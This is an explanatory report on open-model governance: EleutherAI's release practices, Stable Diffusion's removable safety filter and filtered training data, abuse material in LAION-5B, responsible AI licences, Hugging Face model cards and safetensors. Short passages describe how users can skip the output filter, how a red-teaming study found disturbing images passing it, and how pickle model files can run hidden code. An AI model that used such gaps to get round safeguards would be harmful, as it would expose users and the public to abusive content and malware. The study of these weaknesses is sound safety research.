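As a funded institute, EleutherAI still weighs harm before it publishes. It has also made this practice more technical by studying how to make a model safer to release, which volunteers could hardly have done in their spare time. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, about a dozen regular volunteers and a research programme on safeguards for open-weight models.

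But charity did not pay for everything, and the change began before the institute existed. CoreWeave, the sponsor from 2021, donated processors for the filtering work. By the end of 2022, companies and other groups had published so many larger models that GPT-NeoX-20B was only tied for sixth-largest. EleutherAI no longer needed to train big models to give researchers access, so it turned to studying how models work. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a set of mostly small models designed for that research. It has therefore faced fewer hard decisions about release, partly because others had already made more capable models public.

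According to someone involved in the decision, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable funder, turned down an early application from EleutherAI because the group's work seemed mostly to advance AI's abilities, but was interested in paying some of the same people for safety research. Another charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, later recommended $2.6 million over three years for research into how models work internally. The grants probably strengthened an existing interest, since EleutherAI's members had wanted to do such research from the start. They also made it easier to earn a living from studying models than from releasing the largest one available.

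## Stable Diffusion: content filters and training data after a company's release

EleutherAI's main safety decision was whether to publish a model at all. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that EleutherAI supported, published their model within weeks of training it and relied on other precautions. The first were a licence and a filter that checked generated images. Later, the company Stability AI changed the model's training images.

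### Who made the model and who paid

Patrick Esser, of the start-up Runway, and Robin Rombach, a researcher at LMU Munich, led the work. They had helped invent latent diffusion, the technique behind the model. In training, the model compresses a picture, adds random noise and learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and removes it step by step until the result fits the user's words.

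Stable Diffusion needs less computation because it works on compressed images. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. The compressed form is 64 by 64 by 4, according to Microsoft's copy of a later model card, so it contains 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Stable Diffusion could therefore run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web. LAION, which produced the list, is a volunteer group organised as a German non-profit. An automated system selected the more attractive pictures for training, using ratings from early testers.

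Stability AI supplied the computers for Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a month of training on the company's cluster of 4,000 processors. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund analyst, was its early backer, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. In October 2022, two months after the public release, Stability AI raised $101 million from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Coatue, according to Wikipedia's *Stable Diffusion*.

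### Safeguards that users could switch off

Stability AI released the model publicly on August 22, 2022, and its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards that came with it. A Responsible AI licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use. A safety classifier, a second model, checked each finished picture and blocked it if it seemed explicit. The company said the classifier was meant to remove pictures that "may not be desired by the model user". It was on by default, but Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust it.

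OpenAI ran its rival generator, DALL·E 2, on its own servers, where it could refuse a request or withhold a picture. Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion runs it on their own machine. The filter runs after the picture is finished, so the user's software can skip it without affecting the model, and Stability AI cannot tell. Licence violations are also hard to detect, because nobody else sees them unless the user shares the result.

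A removable filter can still spare users explicit pictures they did not ask for, and a business that builds a product on the model can leave it on. But the developers had barely documented what the filter covered, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) had to reverse-engineer it for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. They found that it was meant to block sexual content but did not check for violence or gore, and that disturbing pictures easily got past it. Businesses that relied on the filter had no easy way of knowing this.

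### The dispute over version 1.5

In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face without Stability AI's agreement. According to the Hugging Face employee julien-c, in the discussion *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI asked for the model's removal and called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied in the same discussion that there had been no breach, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI then withdrew the request.

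One commenter quoted the licence of the earlier versions, which irrevocably allowed anyone to distribute models derived from them. If that reading was correct, Stability AI had given up the power to stop the release of version 1.5 when it published those earlier versions.

Some users believed that the company was holding the model back until it could make abusive pictures harder to generate. Others blamed Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress who had asked the White House to consider export controls on models like this one. Safety may well have been a reason for the delay, but the takedown request was based on ownership. As with the GPT-2 replications, one party with a copy could release it even though others preferred to wait. In this case, those others included the company that had paid for the training.

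### Version 2.0 and the filtered training data

Stability AI, which by then employed Rombach, took over exclusive development of the model in 2022, its representative told a US Senate committee (Brooks, 2023). It released version 2.0 on November 24, after removing sexual pictures from the training data with a LAION classifier that scored each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. The cut-off was 0.1, which is described as conservative in the model card in Microsoft's copy. A cut-off that low also removes many harmless pictures.

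Mostaque told users that an open model could not contain both children and sexual content, so the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the nsfw" (not safe for work). A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual acts look like may combine the two, even if no training picture did. An output filter cannot prevent this once the user has switched it off. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) considers a more drastic option, removing every person from the training data. This would prevent such misuse directly, but the model would be far less general than any existing one.

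Many users were angry. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes one who called the change censorship and said the choice belonged "in the hands of the end user". According to Creative Bloq, another complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Others pointed out that the old versions still worked and that hobbyists could train the new one on nude pictures. Mostaque agreed, and compared the model to a pizza base that people could add to as they liked.

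The filtering was weak protection against anyone determined to undo it, because nude pictures are easy to find, unlike the specialist biology texts in EleutherAI's filtering experiment, and a LoRA needs few of them. It mainly affected people who used the model as published.

The filter also made the model worse at drawing people. On December 7, Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had greatly reduced the number of people in the training data. Version 2.1, released that day, used a less aggressive setting that still removed adult content but rejected fewer harmless pictures.

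Users resumed the argument when Stable Diffusion 3 came out in 2024. Stability AI had again filtered the data before training, and users blamed this for the distorted bodies in the model's images, as 404 Media reported. Their explanation is plausible given what happened with version 2.0, but they could not inspect the training data to check it.

### Safety, investors and legal defence

Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating named artists and producing celebrities' faces. Artists were objecting that Stability AI had used their work without consent, and users suspected that the company feared lawsuits. Mostaque did not answer The Verge's question about this, but he denied having removed artists' work from the data. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he attributed the change to a new text encoder, the part of the model that turns a user's words into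 numbers. The earlier encoder, from OpenAI, had learned from many pictures of celebrities and works by artists, and LAION's replacement had not. Some of what looked like legal caution may have been a side effect of the new encoder, though it also suited the company.

The removal of sexual pictures is more plausibly a safety measure. It addressed a specific harm, annoyed some of the company's keenest users and remained when the company backtracked in version 2.1. It also suited a company that had new investors, sold access to its models and faced criticism in Congress. Any requests the investors made are not public, and the timing is equally consistent with pressure from investors and from politicians.

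Some of Stability AI's later wording looks more like legal defence. Its *Stable Safety* limits one commitment to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes the earliest ones. When reporters asked about version 1.5 in 2023, the company stressed that Runway had released it, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). Runway did release version 1.5, but Stability AI had announced the original public release, and that model was trained on Stability AI's computers.

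### The search for abuse images in LAION-5B

The reporters were asking because child sexual abuse material had been found in the training data. David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking LAION-5B for such material in September 2023. Another researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in the captions, according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had already been flagging some of the pictures in online forums since April. LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that such material might be in their datasets, according to chat messages cited in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

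The Stanford researchers examined about 32 million entries without viewing the abuse images, concentrating on entries that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. Their main tool was Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which reduces a picture to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images, and can find a match even if someone has altered the picture slightly. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined PhotoDNA with cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, and with similarity searches and classifiers that suggested new candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could.

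The search found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The report called the confirmed figure a likely "significant undercount", and the researchers had examined only about 0.5% of the dataset. Anyone who had downloaded all the linked pictures probably possessed illegal images without knowing it. Thiel was more cautious about the effect on image generators. Like Mostaque, he thought a model could combine sexual content with children even without training on abuse images, but he expected those images to have some influence, and he worried that repeated copies reinforced the likeness of particular victims.

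Thiel pointed to both inexperience and commercial pressure as causes. He thought the dataset came from "AI enthusiasts who didn't have a ton of experience" with safety measures. He also said competition had led to many generative AI projects being "effectively rushed to market", according to Fortune (2023). LAION had filtered its data for illegal content before release, so the norm existed, but the volunteers' filters missed some of it. LAION had also advised against using the data in finished products, and Knowing Machines notes that developers largely ignored that advice. Stability AI told The Register that it had trained on a filtered part of the dataset, but would not say whether it had known about the problem.

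### Withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION (2023) announced on December 19 that it was taking its datasets offline. It later complained that it had heard about Stanford's findings from the press, one day before the report came out. Software security researchers usually warn developers before publishing, and LAION argued that such a warning would have let it act weeks earlier. Stanford had reported the links to child-protection organisations, but those organisations did not control the dataset.

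LAION hoped to restore the data in January 2024 but did not do so until August 30. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse material. In early 2023, LAION had computed fingerprints of the pictures in its dataset to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford.

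LAION calls the figure of 2,236 links an upper bound and thinks more than half were already dead. The bound covers only material that the organisations had catalogued by July 2024, because the comparison would have missed anything else. LAION also removed, as a precaution, about 65 million entries (1.1% of the dataset) that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries (3%) to remove most sexual content as well.

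Most of the known abuse images had scored above 0.99, so version 2.0's cut-off of 0.1 would have removed nearly all of them from its training data a year before Stanford counted them. Users who thought the filter was merely prudish could not have known this, and Stability AI probably couldn't have either.

Both versions of the new dataset are gated, and users must state their affiliation. LAION still strongly advises against industrial use, although the licence permits it. LAION's safety practice became stricter without a new investor or owner, under pressure from an outside audit and from the law, since LAION had consulted Hamburg's data protection commissioner about its duty to delete the material.

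Models trained on the old data were harder to withdraw. Stanford had recommended that hosts stop distributing them where feasible, and Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, as reported in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Other copies remained, and Civitai's release notes still list version 1.5 among the models its training tool supports.

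### The rules of July 2025

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since July 31 of that year, bans using the company's technology to make sexually explicit content, even of consenting adults. In 2022, Mostaque had defended the filtered model by telling users they could add such content themselves. Stability AI probably wrote the new policy partly to comply with the law, because the policy's list of uses that break AI laws, from social scoring to inferring employees' emotions, closely follows the practices banned by the European Union's AI Act.

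The policy expressly covers people who run the models on their own computers under three of the company's newer licences. The first versions came with a different, irrevocable licence, so the new rules probably do not bind people who already had those copies. However, the policy is also worded to cover anyone who uses "any Stability AI Technology".

Enforcement is a problem even for the newer models. Stability AI promises to report child abuse material to the authorities, but the only penalty it sets out for breaking its rules is loss of access to its products and services. That is little deterrent to someone who already has a copy of the model at home. The company could perhaps sue for breach of a licence, but it would first have to find out who had broken it and how, and by its own count people have downloaded its models more than 150 million times.

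A company can enforce its policies more easily on online services than on downloaded models. The model hub Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its image generator on July 30 to comply with the policy. Users could no longer run those models on Civitai's servers, but copies on their own computers still worked.

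## Responsible AI licences: use restrictions as models are passed on

Stability AI, like many developers, relied on a Responsible AI licence (RAIL) for models that people run on their own computers. Such a licence lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same bans. Whether the bans reach later users therefore depends on thousands of people who had no part in writing them.

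### How the licences work

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) made the founding proposal in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They argued that ethical guidelines for AI were hard to enforce and that laws lagged behind the technology. OpenAI had limited misuse of GPT-2 by withholding most of it, but Contractor and colleagues wanted a less extreme option for developers who preferred to share their work. A licence could let almost anyone use a model while forbidding uses such as large-scale surveillance.

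A responsible AI licence relies on intellectual property law. The owner of a copyright or patent can stop others from using the work, and so can set conditions for its use. Someone who breaks the conditions may be liable for breach of contract, infringement, or both. Contractor and colleagues warned that the owner has to detect the violation and be ready to go to court or arbitration.

The best-known type is OpenRAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) reserves that name for licences that contain use restrictions but otherwise allow unlimited use, modification and distribution, provided the restrictions are passed on with the model. A research-only licence does not qualify. The duty to pass on the terms resembles copyleft, the rule in some free-software licences that modified versions must carry the same licence. But copyleft is meant to keep code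 free for any purpose, and a model under OpenRAIL is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow licences to ban particular fields of use.

The legal basis for use restrictions is uncertain. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets a model's weights, and there is no settled precedent on whether copyright covers them. Without copyright, a publisher would have to rely mainly on contract, which generally binds only people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana publishes a model with a list of banned uses, Ben uploads an adapted copy labelled as free for any purpose, and Chloe downloads Ben's copy. Chloe never agreed to Ana's terms, so Ana may have no claim against her.

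### From BigScience to Meta and Google

Volunteers were the first to put such a licence on a major language model. BigScience was a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, mostly unpaid, which Hugging Face coordinated. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Its licence forbids, among other things, using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Stable Diffusion came out about six weeks later under a related licence, and hobbyists who adapted it also had to pass on the use restrictions.

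Large companies then wrote their own use restrictions. Meta put them in the licence for Llama, and Google put them in a separate policy for its Gemma models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) compared the BigScience, Llama and Gemma terms in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* and found similar bans on harassment in all three. The companies' terms also served commercial purposes. Llama's, for example, included a limit on very large competitors. Still, the companies took up a practice that volunteers had helped to establish and applied it to some of the most widely used open-weight models.

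Other developers have abandoned use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with them, but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI also removed them from Dolma, a dataset for training language models. According to McDuff and colleagues, this allowed the institute to release models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0, another licence without use restrictions.

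Some smaller developers want the licences too. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that assembled a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. In 14 months people used it to create 308 licences, most often of a type that allows only research. Users often chose clauses against disinformation and seldom chose those about warfare or bodily injury, perhaps because they found it harder to imagine a text generator hurting someone physically.

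### One chain from dataset to application

The following example of how licence terms disappear expands a short scenario from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026).

A researcher publishes a collection of captioned drawings under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. A hobbyist trains an image model on the drawings and uploads it to Hugging Face under an OpenRAIL licence. This licence bans harassment and other abuses but allows commercial use, so it drops the researcher's ban on commercial use. Whether the hobbyist has broken the dataset's licence depends on whether a trained model legally counts as an adaptation of its training data, which is disputed.

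A programmer then writes an application that uses the model to illustrate children's stories, and publishes the code on GitHub under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows almost any use as long as people keep its text and the copyright notice. A company that finds the repository sees permission to do nearly anything with the application, and no mention of harassment or the ban on commercial use.

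The programmer could have kept the MIT licence for the code and added the model's licence, with a note that anyone who runs the application must follow it. That would have restored the OpenRAIL bans. It would not have solved the problem with the drawings, because the programmer could not grant commercial rights that the researcher had withheld. To solve that, the programmer would have had to choose another model.

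### Tracing licences into applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), the largest attempt to measure such losses, Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected the licence labels of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. They then searched GitHub for Python code that used the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, and checked that the code ran a model rather than just mentioning one in a comment. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 repositories, so the study traced only a small, popular fraction of the catalogued models into applications.

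They next used ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, to find the licences in each repository. One repository can have several links, because it can use several models and contain several licences. The researchers could classify both the model's licence and the application's licence in 362,424 links. Under their rules, the two licences conflicted in 128,568 of these, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of the conflicts, a permissive licence had replaced a machine-learning licence, their category for OpenRAIL, Llama and similar terms. Most of the rest involved bans on commercial use.

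Only 0.4% of applications built on models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that kind. Such licences made up 0.2% of all licences found in the repositories. Developers who used a restricted model were barely more likely than others to include restrictions, which suggests that most chose a licence for their own code without considering the model's.

The 35.5% figure depends on Jewitt and colleagues' legal assumption that an application must include the terms of any restricted model it uses. When they instead applied a compatibility table based on the European Commission's licensing tool for conventional software, the conflict rate fell to 3.2%. A table from an earlier study gave 1.1%. These older tables largely leave out use restrictions, so they miss the problem the researchers wanted to measure, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the new rules.

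Instead of a copy of the model, an application often contains a line of code that downloads it from Hugging Face when the application runs. The programmer has then not distributed a copy, and the user gets the model from its original page, where the original terms still apply, so a court might find no violation. But the user may never see that page, and so may not learn of the restrictions meant to guide them.

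A missing clause does not prove that a model is being used harmfully. An application that sorts customer reviews may omit the model's ban on harassment even though nobody uses it to harass people. People who intend to abuse a model can ignore a clause that is still there, and some of what the clauses forbid is illegal anyway. Dropping the clause removes a warning to well-meaning users and, possibly, grounds for a complaint against those who abuse the model.

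### Why the published figures differ

Other studies report different figures, mainly because the researchers counted different things. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), for example, examined 317,133 language models.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2025 | Links from popular models to GitHub applications | 35.5% had conflicting licences |
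| *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* | 320,065 pairs of parent and adapted models on Hugging Face | 15% changed licence |
| Ajibode and colleagues | Patterns of licences across generations of language models | 34.8% were incompatible |
| McDuff and colleagues | Models with a licence on Hugging Face in 2025 | 12.1% had use restrictions |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Downloads from Hugging Face in 2025 | 9.7% were of models with acceptable-use terms |
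| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 | 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy |
| Jewitt and colleagues, 2026 | Models labelled with common permissive licences | 95.8% lacked the licence text |

Licences are kept much more often when a model is adapted into another model than when it is used in an application. Someone who uploads an adapted model to Hugging Face can copy the original model's licence label, whereas a programmer on GitHub is choosing a licence for a different kind of work. The 15% figure in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also covers every kind of licence, including the permissive ones that most models carry and that people have little reason to change.

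When people do change a model's licence, they mostly loosen it. *Anatomy* arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of the changes, and 84% of changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Seven of the first eight licences were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL types, and changes from Gemma's terms were most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT. But BLOOM's licence came in the middle of the order and a general OpenRAIL label came near the end, so some people also moved towards use restrictions.

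The 34.8% found by Ajibode and colleagues describes patterns of licences between models and does not involve applications, so its closeness to 35.5% is a coincidence. Lost AI use restrictions made up 19.3% of the incompatibilities, a smaller share than lost bans on commercial use. More than half the models had no licence label. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing labels, and including its predictions raised the incompatible share only to 36.8%. That figure is a rough estimate, because the program was right about 74% of the time in tests.

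The 12.1% from McDuff and colleagues measures how common use restrictions are, not how well they survive as models are passed on. It appears to be a share of the nearly 650,000 models that had any licence, so restricted models would make up less than 5% of all 1.7 million examined. The share had earlier risen from almost nothing in mid-2022 to over 20% within 18 months, so it seems to have fallen since, although the number of restricted models may still have grown.

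Figures weighted by downloads show a similar trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes acceptable-use licences as replacing more open ones, but in its yearly figures their share fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Models with no documented licence made up 31.2% of downloads in 2025. The rise of use restrictions was therefore real but happened early. The higher figure from Chae and colleagues counts each of 500 popular models once, regardless of downloads, and includes policies outside the licence, such as Gemma's.

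The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues checked for the licence text and copyright notice that permissive licences require anyone redistributing the work to include. It covered only models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause, all permissive licences, so it did not measure the loss of use restrictions. Only 3.2% of the models had both the text and the notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. A model can therefore count as permissive in every other study and still lack the licence text.

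### Why the terms disappear

The 2026 audit suggests that developers drop use restrictions more from inattention than from a wish to misuse models. If they mainly wanted to escape the bans, they should take more care with terms that are easy to follow, such as crediting the author. But the researchers found 2,104 links from models with complete paperwork to applications, and the application preserved the model's copyright notice in only 121 of them (5.75%).

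Hugging Face is designed to treat a licence mainly as a label in the model card, while GitHub projects usually keep the full text in a separate file. This probably explains much of the difference in licence paperwork between the two sites, but it cannot explain why programmers on GitHub left out notices that the model's publisher had supplied in full.

Prominent organisations, as well as careless hobbyists, omit licence information. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 such organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. Only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. These organisations have lawyers, so the more likely explanation is that nobody had made including them part of publishing a model.

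Companies that reuse models may also add pressure, because a developer who wants businesses to adopt an application has a reason to choose a licence their lawyers already know. *Anatomy* suggests that market and behavioural pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. However, hobbyists who believe in open source would make the same choice without a commercial motive, and the studies do not distinguish between these motives. The GitHub searches also miss companies' private code, where much commercial reuse happens.

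For the same reason, the data cannot show what commercialisation did to these licences. None of the studies compares the same projects before and after they took money, or company repositories with personal ones. Large investments in image generation and use restrictions on popular models also arrived within months of each other in 2022, so there is no long earlier period to use as a baseline.

The lack of enforcement is a more convincing cause, though the evidence for it is indirect. McDuff and colleagues note that use restrictions have yet to be standardised or tested in court, and that developers have few ways to detect violations. Copyleft software licences are a useful comparison because owners have enforced them for years, and in 2024 a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for breaches of one. In the study that found 0.4% retention for machine-learning licences, 25.3% of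 applications built on copyleft models kept a copyleft licence. Some of that difference must come from programmers' belief in copyleft rather than fear of a lawsuit.

Some publishers weaken their own restrictions. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy that the model cards do not mention. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad permission leaves no room for such a policy, and that American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that users had no real notice of. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models they studied.

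Gating gives users notice of the terms by requiring them to accept before they can download the model. This strengthens the publisher's position against the first person who downloads it, but if that person uploads an adapted copy without a gate, the next user can download the copy without accepting any terms. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, gated models made up almost none of the downloads up to 2022 and about 3.6% in 2025.

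## Hugging Face: model documentation and file security

The next user of a model learns about its licence restrictions mainly from the model card, which should also include most other warnings about the model. Most cards are on Hugging Face, so the company's templates and software influence what developers write. Hugging Face also decides how to check uploaded files for hidden programs. Documentation and file security both began as good habits among researchers, but they have developed very differently on Hugging Face.

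### From chatbot to model hub

Hugging Face started in 2016 as a company making a chatbot app for teenagers. In late 2018 its engineers published a version of BERT, Google's language model, for the programming framework PyTorch. The code became popular with researchers and grew into Transformers, a free library that lets programmers load many models with the same few commands. The hub began in 2019 as a way to distribute the PyTorch versions of BERT and GPT-2, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

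Sharing public models on the hub is free, so many of the people who publish them pay nothing. Hugging Face earns money from subscriptions, which give companies private storage, access controls and support, and from renting out computers that run models. Its main customers are organisations that use models at work. It has also raised venture capital, including $235 million in 2023 from investors such as Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Nvidia has since agreed to buy the company.

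### What a model card should contain

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google and later at Hugging Face, led the group that proposed model cards in 2018. The cards resemble nutrition labels on food. A full card describes how the developer trained and tested the model, what it is for, where it fails, how much energy training used and how to run it.

A useful card for a model that flags abusive comments, for example, would name the websites the training comments came from and the languages they were in. It would give separate error rates for comments from different groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. It might also warn against banning users based on the model's output alone.

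On Hugging Face, the card is a text file shown on the model's main page. The company provides a template and guidelines, but many developers ignore them. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined all 74,970 models on the hub in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers, two of whom worked for Hugging Face, used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

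| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model and left out what could go wrong with it. Popular models had better cards, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards, but most still had no section on limitations. When there was one, it nearly always included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use. These disclaimers protect the developer but give users little information about when the model fails.

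Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 came word for word from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, Hugging Face's tools for training models without writing code. These tools automatically fill in part of the model card.

Later studies with smaller samples found a similar imbalance. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 cards covered the model's design, test scores and computing needs, but several safety-related categories appeared in fewer than half. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 cards for popular models contained text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

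Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, then subtracted the change for 92 similar models that received no new card, to remove any rise or fall that affected the whole site. The newly documented models gained a moderate number of downloads, so developers who want an audience have some reason to write a card. The experiment does not show whether users valued the warnings or only the instructions.

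Each model card took about 40 minutes to write. At that rate, writing cards for all the models that lacked one in October 2022 would have taken about 29,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. A well-funded company could have paid for that, but the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks.

### Decline or dilution

The average quality of documentation can fall without any developer becoming less careful. If 100 developers each publish one well-documented model and 900 newcomers then each publish one with no model card, the share of documented models falls from 100% to 10%. This is a real possibility on Hugging Face, which held about 39 times as many models in 2026 as in October 2022.

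The simplest measures of documentation have improved. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found in 2025 that 67% of 1.86 million models had a model card, up from 43% in Liang and colleagues' data. The average length had risen to 436 words. A few very long cards inflate that average, and the two studies may have counted words differently, but even the median was 238 words.

The finding that documentation is getting thinner comes from *Anatomy*, which compared adapted models with the models they were adapted from, not one year with another. On average, the original model's card is about twice as long as the adapted model's. About 30% of adapted models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which is much rarer in the originals' cards.

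A short model card is reasonable if it refers readers to the original model's card and describes what the new developer changed. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards or give it new biases, and software that writes a card automatically cannot detect either change. Hugging Face's training software lists the technical settings and leaves a placeholder under intended uses and limitations for the developer to fill in.

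Dilution matters less for the models people use. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5% of the hub's repositories, the pages that hold a model's files, account for 99.2% of downloads. A study of popular models therefore gives a better idea of what a typical user sees.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models, out of 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. For each one, a program collected the available information into a bill of materials, a standard list of a product's components and their origins. The fields that the standard requires were always complete, but even for these models, which people do use, the fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental effects were mostly weak or empty. The program may have missed information that developers gave in ordinary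 prose, so the results probably understate what the model cards contain.

The strongest evidence of decline concerns training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined the 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, 2,875 models in all. Through 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025. Models with undisclosed training data rose from 9.8% of downloads to 43.1%.

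The sample contains only popular models, so obscure uploads cannot explain this change. But the kind of model that was popular also changed. Before 2023, most were small models that classified text or turned it into numbers for search, and many were trained on well-known public datasets. Later ones were more often large text generators. The study does not follow the same developers over time, so it does not show how many of them became more secretive and how many lost their users to developers who had always been secretive.

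*Economies* suggests that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become larger and more valuable. Lawsuits over copyrighted training data probably add to the pressure, because publishing a list of sources gives potential claimants evidence. Commercial value is a plausible cause of the decline, but companies' own models fell from 69% to 37% of downloads over the same period, while individual users' share more than doubled. Many individuals adapt a company's model and cannot disclose training data that the company never described.

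### A file format that could run hidden code

Opening a model file can run malicious code on a computer. For years, most PyTorch models came in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects in memory, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can therefore publish a model that works normally but also steals passwords when somebody opens it. Security specialists had known about the danger for years, but EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* noted that many people in machine learning were unaware of it.

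Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then the header, which lists the name and type of each block of numbers, and then the numbers. The file contains no instructions, so the software that opens it only has to copy numbers into memory. This does not make the model trustworthy, because somebody could still have trained it to give harmful answers.

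A new format can have flaws of its own, so Hugging Face, together with EleutherAI and Stability AI, commissioned an audit from the security firm Trail of Bits. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) addressed their *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* to all three organisations, while Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) lists only EleutherAI as the client and records two weeks' work. EleutherAI's announcement does not give each organisation's share of the cost.

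The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but they did find that missing checks allowed a file to be built that different programs would read as different formats. The developers fixed this, and the three organisations published the full report. In April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors to a neutral host, the PyTorch Foundation (2026), part of the Linux Foundation, so the format no longer depends on whoever owns Hugging Face.

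### How developers came to use it

Hugging Face first tried to persuade developers to convert their files. It built a tool that produced a safetensors copy of a model and sent it to the model's owner, who could accept it with a few clicks. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that owners had accepted only 13.9% of these offers and left 83.5% unanswered. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, so many offers probably went to people who no longer maintained their models. Some owners who responded reported that the converted model failed to load or performed worse.

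The tool still accounted for most of the early progress. Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors but still active in 2024. Of the 418 updates that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from the tool. Nearly all the owners who added safetensors files also kept the old ones, so a user could still open the less safe version. One developer said the main attraction of safetensors was much faster loading, not safety.

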